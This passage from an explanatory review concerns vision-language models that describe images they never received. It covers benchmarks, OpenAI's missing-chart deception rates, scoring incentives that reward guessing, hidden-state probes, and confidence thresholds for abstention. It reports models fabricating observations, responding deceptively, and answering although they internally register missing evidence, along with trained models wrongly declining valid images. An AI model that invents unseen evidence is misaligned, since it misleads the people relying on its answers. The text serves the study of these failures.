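In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus endorses the study by Asadi and colleagues and argues that many jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as architecture, are probably safe until new techniques arrive. That goes well beyond the evidence, because a high score without images shows that a test is poor at measuring vision, but doesn't show how well a model sees. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

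*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) blames the benchmarks and rejects the popular reading that models bypass images completely. That explanation fits the accuracy results, where a correct guess scores the same as an answer based on the image, but it doesn't explain the invented licence plate, because that question offered no options and gave no clue to the number. Better questions would fix the benchmarks, but models would still describe images they had not received, so that problem needs a different remedy.

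### When the prompt admits that the image is missing

Researchers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table, adding a sentence that said the image had been removed and asked for the model's best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower on all three than when they removed the image without telling the model. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, telling the model lowered accuracy in 23, raised it in five and made no difference in two.

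They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when asked to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had the image. If so, asking models to guess underestimates how many questions they can answer without the image.

The drop is consistent enough to take seriously, but the explanation is speculative. The extra sentence revealed that the image was missing and changed the task by asking for a guess and a reason, and any of these changes could have affected the answers. Testing a prompt that mentioned the missing image but kept the original instructions would help to separate their effects. The experiment also covered only one model.

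### Removing the compromised questions

To repair existing benchmarks, the study proposes a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and removes the questions that it gets right too.

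Without the optional step, B-Clean removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. It removes many good questions along with the compromised ones, because models can guess the right answer by chance. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%.

The remaining questions are those that every model answered incorrectly without the image. The cleaned set therefore resembles the second photos in VQA v2, where the answer that the wording suggests is often wrong. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, even though it now had the images. The model may have kept choosing the answer that the words suggested, or the remaining questions may be unusually hard or have faulty answer keys.

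The model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. They were within two points of each other on both cleaned sets, which have only 514 and 428 questions, so the swaps could easily be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are relative to the models used in the cleaning and shouldn't be compared with scores from other models.

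### OpenAI's missing charts

OpenAI runs a similar test with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It removes all the charts and counts how often a model responds deceptively. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5, gives a rate of 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5 thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 thinking to admit when an input was missing.

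The improvement did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for the next two models, with two versions of the test:

| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict prompt might read "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to say that the chart is missing. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the format instruction instead of abstaining. This accounts for the gap between GPT-5.2's strict and lenient scores, but not for the rest of the rise from GPT-5.1. Even with the lenient format, GPT-5.2 was 20 points worse than GPT-5.1, which did no better with that format than with the strict one. For a catalogue, the strict version is more relevant because a form that accepts only a fabric name creates the same conflict.

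Differences between the tests may explain why the 9% for GPT-5 thinking is so far below the Stanford average of more than 60%. The Stanford average covers models from three companies, and some of the GPT models ran with their reasoning switched off. The two tests also used different prompts, and Stanford's questions covered 20 subjects while OpenAI's covered only charts. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 thinking on requests with missing images.

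The definitions also differ. The Stanford judge counted a reply as a failure if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. Under that definition, a model that never noticed the missing chart could make up a number without being deceptive. The later system card describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, which is closer to out-of-context answering. A hedged guess might then count as a failure for OpenAI but not for the Stanford judge.

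These differences could explain why the results differ, but showing that the two tests agree would require using the same models, prompts and definition on both sets of questions. The prompt's wording alone can change the rate by tens of percentage points, as it did for GPT-5.2 and in the Stanford study, so a figure for how often a model invents a missing image means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

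### Newer models

Companies have since replaced all of these models, and the figures for their successors are hard to compare. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.8%. However, a missing attachment may not be an image, and an unfilled placeholder is a visible sign that something has gone wrong.

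According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs". The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead measure whether that model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images.

Independent studies from 2026 still find high mirage rates. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten subject areas. The irrelevant evidence included unrelated, blank and noisy images, so these rates concern a different failure from answering with no image at all. A shop could encounter this failure when a seller uploads the wrong photo.

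### What training leaves out

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from ordinary training, which rewards a model for correctly answering questions about images. If the question alone makes "cotton" likely enough, the model can do well without learning to examine the cloth. Scoring rules that reward guessing may strengthen the habit. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not look inside the models or retrain them with different data.

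*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) identifies a more specific gap in the usual training data, which contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never gets feedback on how it responds to one. To test a remedy, the researchers trained ten models to handle three cases: the correct image, a blank image, and a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about. For the striped shirt, the third case might be a photo of a different shirt.

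Before training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with invalid images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and the remaining ones were on wrong images of the right kind. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid. The judge in this study compared each reply with a caption of the image the model actually received, and the researchers checked the judge against 420 human labels.

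This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because changing the training changed the behaviour. It supports the idea that models answer blindly partly because nothing has taught them not to. But the training had two stages, including one that taught the model to match questions with their correct images, so the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from filling the gap in the data.

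### Is the image encoder to blame?

Some errors may begin in the image encoder. If the encoder loses the small print on a care label, the language model can't use it and may give the usual washing temperature instead.

Weak encoding cannot explain mirages when the model is given no image, because there is nothing to encode. It also seems unlikely to explain mirages on blank images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained only adapters, small sets of added weights, in the language model. The models then stopped answering questions about blank images, although the encoder was unchanged.

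He and Chen's comparison of prompts supports the same conclusion for real photos. With the same photos and encoder, GPT-5.4 mini identified far more of the unanswerable questions when asked whether the image was enough to answer them. The encoder's vectors must therefore have contained enough information to show that most of these questions were unanswerable, or at least that they might be.

The encoder could still cause errors about fine detail. The mirages that remained after training occurred when the image was the right kind but the wrong one, so the model had to detect a subtle mismatch. Enlarging the relevant part of the photo, or replacing the encoder, while keeping everything else the same would test this. If the errors then fell, poor encoding would be a likely cause.

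### Objects that usually appear together

A model can also invent something because of what the image shows. For example, it may report a keyboard that isn't there because the image shows a laptop. This differs from a language prior because the suggestion comes from the picture, so tests without images can't detect it.

POPE's results fit this explanation, since InstructBLIP made far more errors on POPE's adversarial questions than on its random ones. The comparison shows which mistakes to expect, but it doesn't establish their cause, because it varies the questions and not the training data. Objects that often appear together may also be harder to rule out for other reasons. On a cluttered desk, for example, a keyboard could be partly hidden. To show that the training data cause the errors, researchers would have to train two models on data that differ only in how often the objects appear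 together.

### Attention in long answers

Another explanation is that the image receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the answer grows. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, so in a longer answer the image shares that weight with more text. With 500 image tokens, 100 text tokens and an even distribution, the image would receive 83% of the weight at the start of the answer and 50% after another 400 tokens. Real heads do not distribute their weight evenly, but a declining share would fit the finding that invented objects tend to appear late in a caption.

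That finding is only a correlation. Captions often begin with the largest and clearest objects, so the later ones may be harder to see. Li and colleagues changed the prompt, which made captions longer and errors more common, but this doesn't isolate the effect of attention either, because longer captions mention more objects and so have more chances for error.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, measured attention directly and found no significant reduction in total attention to the image when models hallucinated. The values for hallucinated and faithful outputs largely overlapped. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that models hallucinate because too little of their attention goes to the image overall.

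They propose that the trouble lies in particular heads at particular moments, just before the model produces a word. They give each head a risk score:

$$S = m_{\text{sys}} \times H_{\text{vis}}$$

Here $m_{\text{sys}}$ is the head's weight on the system instructions, the standing text that specifies how the model should behave. $H_{\text{vis}}$ is the entropy of the head's weights over the image, which is high when the weights are spread across many patches and low when they are concentrated on a few.

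Suppose the shirt photo has only four patches. One head puts 20% of its weight on the instructions and 97% of its image weight on the collar, with 1% on each of the other patches. Its entropy is 0.17 and its score is 0.03. Another head puts 60% of its weight on the instructions and spreads its image weight evenly, so its entropy is 1.39 and its score is 0.83. The second head is the risky one because it takes little specific information from the photo and a lot from instructions that don't describe the shirt.

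The score, combined across heads, distinguished hallucinated from faithful outputs with an AUROC of 81.8%. This is also a correlation, and the score is not obviously a better predictor than an object's position in the caption. Position did about as well in Chen and colleagues' study, which used other models and data.

Yu and colleagues then increased attention to the image uniformly, but the peak on the system instructions remained. Weakening the risky heads removed it, and the full method improved CHAIR by 22.9%. This is better evidence that the heads contribute to hallucination than the risk score alone. But the full method also blends the altered model's word scores with those of the original model, so the gain does not measure the heads' effect alone. Comparing this result with one from weakening the same number of randomly chosen heads, while keeping the blending, would isolate that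 effect.

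## Why does a model answer when its hidden states register missing evidence?

He and Chen's comparison of prompts suggests that models can often detect that evidence is missing and still answer. One possible reason is that developers grade and train models in ways that reward answering. Another, compatible with the first, is that the model computes a signal that evidence is missing but this signal has too little influence on the reply.

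### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away $k$ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - k(1 - p) = p(1 + k) - k$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

Take the striped shirt's washing temperature, and suppose "30 °C" has a 40% chance of being right:

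| Penalty $k$ | Answering pays above | Expected score for "30 °C" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | Abstain |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests work this way, and that this keeps models hallucinating. They compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will have higher accuracy. Developers who choose their data, training methods and final models by accuracy will therefore tend to favor models that guess.

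Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

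### Where the guesses come from

The same work explains why a model has plausible guesses to offer. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn the format of a birthday from thousands of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues relate this to a simpler task, in which a classifier sees an even mix of valid statements and random errors and has to tell them apart. They prove that, approximately,

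$$\text{rate of generated errors} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{rate of classification errors}$$

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. A model can hallucinate less than this by abstaining, which is why *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says hallucinations are not inevitable.

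Like a birthday, a shirt's washing temperature has a regular format and a value that has to be looked up. But the theorem does not predict how often a model will invent a temperature, because it measures errors against a different standard. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework behind this work, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. The 2025 version divides statements into valid ones and errors, and neither version's standard depends on whether a particular listing supports the answer.

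### Objections to the incentive argument

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that guessing raises a model's score, but not that this is why today's models guess. Vempala, a co-author, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title. A direct test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would lose points for wrong answers, and compare how often they guess.

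The experiment in the *Nature* version tests something else: whether a scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a known remedy. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues then put the scoring rule in the prompt. Under the stated rules, the remedy beat the ordinary models at every penalty. (With no penalty, they changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

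The ordinary models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. Changing the rules of a test therefore doesn't remove overconfidence by itself, and developers would also have to train models for the new score.

OpenAI argues that even better models will sometimes have to guess or abstain, because some real questions have no available answer and accuracy can never reach 100%. Giving a model a search tool doesn't change the incentive, since benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these are too few to outweigh the many that reward guessing. They would rather add a stated penalty for wrong answers to the tests that developers already use.

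Even a penalty for wrong answers does not make a model check for evidence. Suppose again that 80% of kurtas are cotton and that none of 100 listings gives the fabric. At $k = 3$, a model that always answers "cotton" scores $80 - 3 \times 20 = 20$, while one that always abstains scores 0. The penalty has to exceed 4 before abstaining scores higher. A shop that wants only supported answers would have to mark "cotton" as wrong for all 100 listings, including the 80 where it is true.

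Tests that include unanswerable questions and give a point for recognising them reduce the incentive to guess without penalising wrong answers. If a model estimates a 50% chance that a question is unanswerable and a 30% chance that its best answer is right, abstaining has the higher expected score. In a test where nearly every question has an answer, the chance that a question is unanswerable is close to zero, so guessing has the higher expected score.

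### What visual training data reward

The incentive argument concerns language models in general. For vision-language models, He and Chen hypothesize that instruction tuning and preference training both favour replies with content, so models tend to start answering regardless of what their hidden states contain. They don't count how many questions in the usual visual instruction data lack an answer, so it is hard to say how large the gap is.

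In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) retrained LLaVA on its original instruction data plus examples from several other tasks, including unanswerable questions from VizWiz. The retrained model was better at identifying unanswerable questions. This is indirect evidence that the original data contained too few of them, but training on VizWiz would probably have improved the model's VizWiz score in any case.

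### Reading answerability from hidden states

To find out whether a model registers missing evidence, researchers use a linear probe. They leave the model unchanged, collect its hidden states for questions with known labels, and find a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state that separates the two groups. He and Chen used a particularly simple version. They averaged the hidden states of answerable and unanswerable questions separately, and took the direction $d$ from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, scaled to length 1. The score of a new hidden state $h$ is

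$$z = \frac{(h - c) \cdot d}{\sigma}$$

where $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the scores. A positive score means that the question looks answerable.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for answerable questions and (1, 1) for unanswerable ones. The direction is (1, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with hidden state (2.5, 4) is 0.5 past the midpoint on the answerable side. Its second number is unusual but doesn't affect this result, because both averages have the same second number.

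He and Chen applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,226 questions from VAD-R to find the direction and 326 others to test it. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. AUROC is the chance that an answerable question scores higher than an unanswerable one. At layer 31, it was 92.0% when the prompt told the model to judge answerability and 90.0% when the prompt simply asked the question. Both results used the direction found with the judging prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 94.5% and 94.0% at layer 22. Yet when simply asked the question, the 3B model declined only 13% of the unanswerable test questions.

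Zhao and colleagues had found something similar two years earlier without looking at hidden states. They trained a linear probe on the scores that a model gave to every token in its vocabulary (32,000 for LLaVA) just before it wrote the first word. On VizWiz, the probe reached an AUROC of about 90% for LLaVA, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. Probes on the second and third words did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the scores become less informative as the model writes because each new word depends on the answer it has already begun.

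### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, look at how the first word tips one way or the other. Their study concerns text only: ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answering questions from three text datasets. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and all the rest. The commit-abstain margin compares the top score in each group:

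$$\Delta = z_{\text{best answering token}} - z_{\text{best abstaining token}}$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do.

The final hidden state is the sum of contributions from all the model's attention heads and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The margin is therefore a sum of contributions too. If the early parts of a model add 6 to the margin in favour of answering and the later parts subtract 3, the margin is 3 and the model still answers.

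Nguyen and colleagues trained a switch for each part of a model to find which parts influence the margin between answering and abstaining, and found that a median of 5.2% do. In all ten models, the parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining acted later and often failed to shift the margin in favour of abstaining. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81.1%, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

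Late correction can't be the whole explanation, though. If the abstaining parts of the model were merely too weak, amplifying them should have reduced unsupported answers, but even a thousandfold increase hardly did. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold, by contrast, nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

Summing the contributions also seems to lose some information. A small classifier given the separate contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin. Part of that gain may come from training on labelled examples, which can teach the classifier a better cut-off than zero.

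It is unclear how much of this applies to vision-language models. The text models leaned towards abstaining on 73% of unanswerable questions, whereas the open vision-language models in He and Chen's study declined to answer 11% when simply asked. The questions were very different, but the gap is large enough that the vision-language models may have a further problem.

### Does the probe detect missing evidence?

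A probe finds whatever separates answerable from unanswerable questions, which may not be whether the evidence is present. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder and turns images and text into comparable vectors. A probe on CLIP's vectors for the VizWiz photo and question reached an AUROC of 86%, close to LLaVA's 90%. With the photo alone it reached 80%, and with the question alone 72%. Neither the photo nor the question should be enough on its own to decide whether the photo answers the question, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is biased. A probe could do quite well on VizWiz by detecting blur alone.

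VAD-R is much better protected, because its construction removed most of the cues in the question or the photo alone. But its questions share a source and a style, so a probe that works on them may not work elsewhere. He and Chen trained a first-token probe like Zhao and colleagues' for the 3B model, and it had an AUROC of 90.7% on VAD-R, 57.1% on TUBench and 55.6% on UNK-VQA. The last two tests contain code, geometry and edited pictures, so some loss was likely, but the probe was barely better than chance on them. If it had found a general signal of missing evidence, it should have done better on those tests.

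A study of simulated videos gives more encouraging results. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built 1,404 pairs in which a single change makes a question unanswerable. In some pairs a wall hides the outcome, or the video stops before it. In others the video stays the same and the question changes, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that isn't there. They trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B for one kind of change and tested them on another. The last column covers only unanswerable items that the model had answered, each with its answerable partner:

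| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | False premise | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| Video stops early | Hidden outcome | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Hidden outcome | Video stops early | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| False premise | Unobservable detail | 57.3% | 50.7% |

The last column rules out the possibility that the probe only detects when the model is about to refuse, since in the first three rows the signal was there even when the model went on to answer. A visual cue is also unlikely to explain the first row, because a probe trained on walls worked on questions with false premises. However, Pramono and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each row, so the figures are somewhat too high. The last row also shows that the signal isn't fully general.

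Detectors that use a model's internal signals to find invented objects in captions may respond to a word's position instead of the image. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting the sentences before a word, which moved it earlier in the caption, and comparing the effect with that of replacing those sentences with uninformative text. Position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the drop in hallucination scores for two detectors that use attention, but only about 20% for one that compares hidden states. When a prompt made hallucinations occur earlier in the caption, detectors that depended on position could do little better than chance.

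Answerability probes can't use this shortcut, because they read the model before it has written anything. They could still use others, such as the type of object in the question. Chen and colleagues' method of changing the suspected cue while keeping the evidence the same, then checking whether the score changes, would work here too.

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A hidden state might encode the size of a care label in the photo, and a probe could learn that small labels are unreadable, even if the model never uses size to judge whether a label is readable. A high AUROC therefore isn't enough to show that the model knows the evidence is missing.

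He and Chen tried to make the signal more effective by training the 3B model so that its answerability score when asked a question directly matched its score under the judging prompt. The model then made the correct decision to answer or abstain 77.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 76.7% achieved by similar training without the matching. They found that switching to the judging prompt moves the hidden state mainly in directions that don't affect the score. This suggests that the prompt works largely by changing something else, perhaps how the model turns the signal into a reply. But the two scores were already almost equally accurate, so matching them had little room to help.

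Pramono and colleagues have more direct evidence that the signal can affect the reply. They pushed the hidden states along a similar direction, and this changed how often models abstained. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a push towards abstaining had almost no effect unless the prompt also allowed the model to say "I don't know". The signal may therefore have little effect on the reply to an ordinary question, which doesn't offer that option.

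### Failures of perception

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "expression, not perception". Their strongest evidence is the effect of changing the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of the unanswerable items with an ordinary prompt, and on 83% when instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Its abstentions on answerable items rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%, whereas a model that couldn't perceive the difference would have become more cautious about both kinds of item.

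Other results in the same study are consistent with a failure of perception. With the ordinary prompt, none of the 16 models answered more than 72% of the answerable items correctly, although those videos contained the necessary information. GPT-5 Pro detected 23.8% of the false premises but only 0.4% of the videos that stopped too soon. When Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, between 87% and 99% of each model's answers described something that wasn't in the video.

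When a model invents an observation, it may have misperceived the video, or it may have settled on an answer and made up an observation to go with it. The reasoning that some models write before they answer can help distinguish the two. For the version of Qwen3-VL that does this, 24% of the reasoning texts behind its unsupported answers contained doubts that the final answer left out, so in those cases the model had at least registered a problem. The other 76% don't show which of the two happened.

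Reasoning did not reliably help models abstain, either. Qwen3-VL abstained on 29% of the unanswerable items with reasoning, compared with 38% for the version without it, while reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate from 34% to 49%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation. Incentives would then again be the explanation, but they did not test this.

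He and Chen's results by type of question also point to a mixture of causes. When told to judge whether questions were answerable, Qwen2.5-VL-3B caught every unanswerable question about reading text or locating objects, but only 43% of those about counting. So with counting, the small model often fails to recognise the problem in the first place. The 7B version caught 78% of the counting questions, and Qwen3.6-27B caught nearly all of them but still answered most when simply asked. At least in this model family, larger models get better at recognising the problem without a matching improvement in how they respond.

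A model that fails to detect missing evidence needs a different remedy from one that detects it but answers anyway. If a care label is blurred, a shop can check for both failures by asking the model whether the label is readable before asking for the temperature. If the model wrongly answers yes, it needs a sharper photo or better vision. If it answers no but still gives the temperature as "30 °C", a sharper photo would make this label readable but wouldn't stop the model from answering when it detects that evidence is missing.

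## Can a confidence score tell a system when to abstain?

Even if the model doesn't decline to answer, a shop's software can give each answer a confidence score and withhold those below a threshold, leaving the field blank or passing the question to a person. This is called selective prediction. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, traces the optimal rule for rejecting uncertain cases to work by Chow in 1970. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought the approach to questions about images. One way to evaluate such a system is to measure recall at 90% precision, as with MoEMoE, where a limit on errors sets the threshold.

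### What a wrong answer costs

A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually also lowers risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. To compare systems with a single number, Whitehead and colleagues introduced effective reliability. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a withheld one earns 0, averaged over all questions:

$$\Phi_c = \frac{\text{right answers} - c \times \text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

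Their full version also gives partial credit for an answer that only a few annotators gave.

Suppose a system faces 1,000 product questions and the shop can choose among three thresholds:

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Coverage | Risk | $\Phi_1$ | $\Phi_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 100% | 30% | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Medium | 600 | 540 | 60% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| High | 300 | 294 | 30% | 2% | 0.29 | 0.26 |

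The medium threshold is best if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, and the high one is best if the penalty is five times the reward. Only the medium threshold lets through a further 300 answers, of which 246 (82%) are right. If the penalty is $c$ times the reward, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% at $c = 1$ and 83% at $c = 5$. The 300 answers are therefore well above the limit in the first case and just below it in the second. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows, with a rescaled version of the score, that a system gains more than it loses overall only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the same limit.

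If the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the shop can use $c/(1+c)$ as the threshold. Otherwise it has to try different thresholds on a sample of checked answers. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a shop that wants to cap risk. The shop picks the lowest threshold at which even a pessimistic estimate of the risk stays under the cap. The guarantee that risk will stay under the cap holds only if new questions resemble the sample.

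Whitehead and colleagues tested four models on VQA v2. The most accurate, CLIP-ViL, was right about 70% of the time. With a trained selector deciding which answers to release, the cost of an error changed its behaviour a great deal:

| Cost $c$ | Coverage | Risk | $\Phi_c$ | $\Phi_c$ if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.1% | 18.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 39.6% | 5.4% | 0.26 | −1.53 |
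| 100 | 11.4% | 0.6% | 0.08 | −21.63 |

The selector is a small network that predicts how accurate an answer is from the model's internal vectors for the image, the question and the answer. At a risk of 1%, it let CLIP-ViL answer 15.6% of the questions, compared with 6.8% for a threshold on the model's own probabilities. A perfect selector would have let it answer 65.7% at the same risk, so most of the withheld answers were right. At a risk of 10%, the selector's gain over the threshold was under two percentage points.

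### Five confidence signals

A selector like this needs training data and access to the model's internals. Several other signals need no training:

- **Token probability.** The software reads how likely the model considered the tokens it wrote, or the entropy of the probabilities at each step. In the earlier washing example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability.
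- **Self-evaluation.** The model receives its own answer and has to choose between "true" and "false". The score is the probability of "true" as a share of the two.
- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to write a number, such as 90%, next to its answer.
- **Agreement across rephrasings.** The software asks the same question in different words and counts how often the answer stays the same.
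- **Semantic entropy.** The software asks the identical question many times at a high temperature, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

Token probability and self-evaluation need the model's token scores, which some commercial models don't expose. The other three can work from the text of the replies alone.

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared most of these signals on twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones:

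| Signal | Relative cost | Short answers | One-sentence answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 75% | 64% | 57% |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 73% | 64% | 72% |

Token entropy depends heavily on temperature because a low temperature shifts probability from the alternatives to the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "30" in the washing example rises from 0.67 to 0.99995 and the entropy falls to 0.0005, although the model's underlying scores are the same. Semantic entropy has a related weakness on short answers, because the samples are often identical. For multiple-choice questions, ten samples fell into only about two groups on average. In a long answer, the entropy of any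 one token is weak evidence of whether the whole answer is right.

Most product attributes need only a word or two, so token entropy at a temperature of 1 would be a sensible first choice for a shop that can read the token scores. No signal was good enough for the safety-critical uses that Seifi and colleagues had in mind. On short answers, the models could answer 51% of the questions at a risk of 20% using the best signal, compared with roughly 78% under a perfect ranking.

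Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect but one of the weakest. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that the confidence vision-language models state is persistently miscalibrated. Training can improve calibration without making confidence depend more on the image. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied the part of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning that describes the image, and the model's confidence hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After calibration training, the share was 70% to 79%.

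### Asking the question again in other words

In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) designed the rephrasing method for models that are available only through an API. They first showed that token confidence alone was not enough to decide when to abstain. BLIP, an early open model, was almost always right on VQA v2 once they discarded the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence. But on questions that need outside knowledge, and on questions written to fool such models, about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after they discarded the least confident half.

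One method checks whether BLIP, a vision-language model, repeats its answer when the question is rephrased. A small model receives the photo and BLIP's answer and writes questions that should lead to that answer. BLIP then answers those questions. Many of them are not true rephrasings of the original. For a photo of surfers and the answer "1", they included "what is white on the ground?" Even so, answers that BLIP repeated for more of the new questions were more often right.

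Khan and Fu report that, on the outside-knowledge questions, BLIP could answer 25% at a risk of 20% using confidence alone. Among the questions where all five rephrasings agreed, which made up about 40% of the set, it could answer 44% at the same risk, or about 18% of all the questions. Agreement identified easier questions, but using it as a strict filter would have reduced the number of answers. It was even less useful on the questions written to fool models.

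### Semantic entropy in radiology

A test of semantic entropy on medical images appeared in *European Radiology* in February 2026. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, put 706 questions about scans to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each at a temperature of 1. The same model then compared the replies in pairs, and two replies joined the same group only if each implied the other. If $p_i$ is the share of replies in group $i$, the score is

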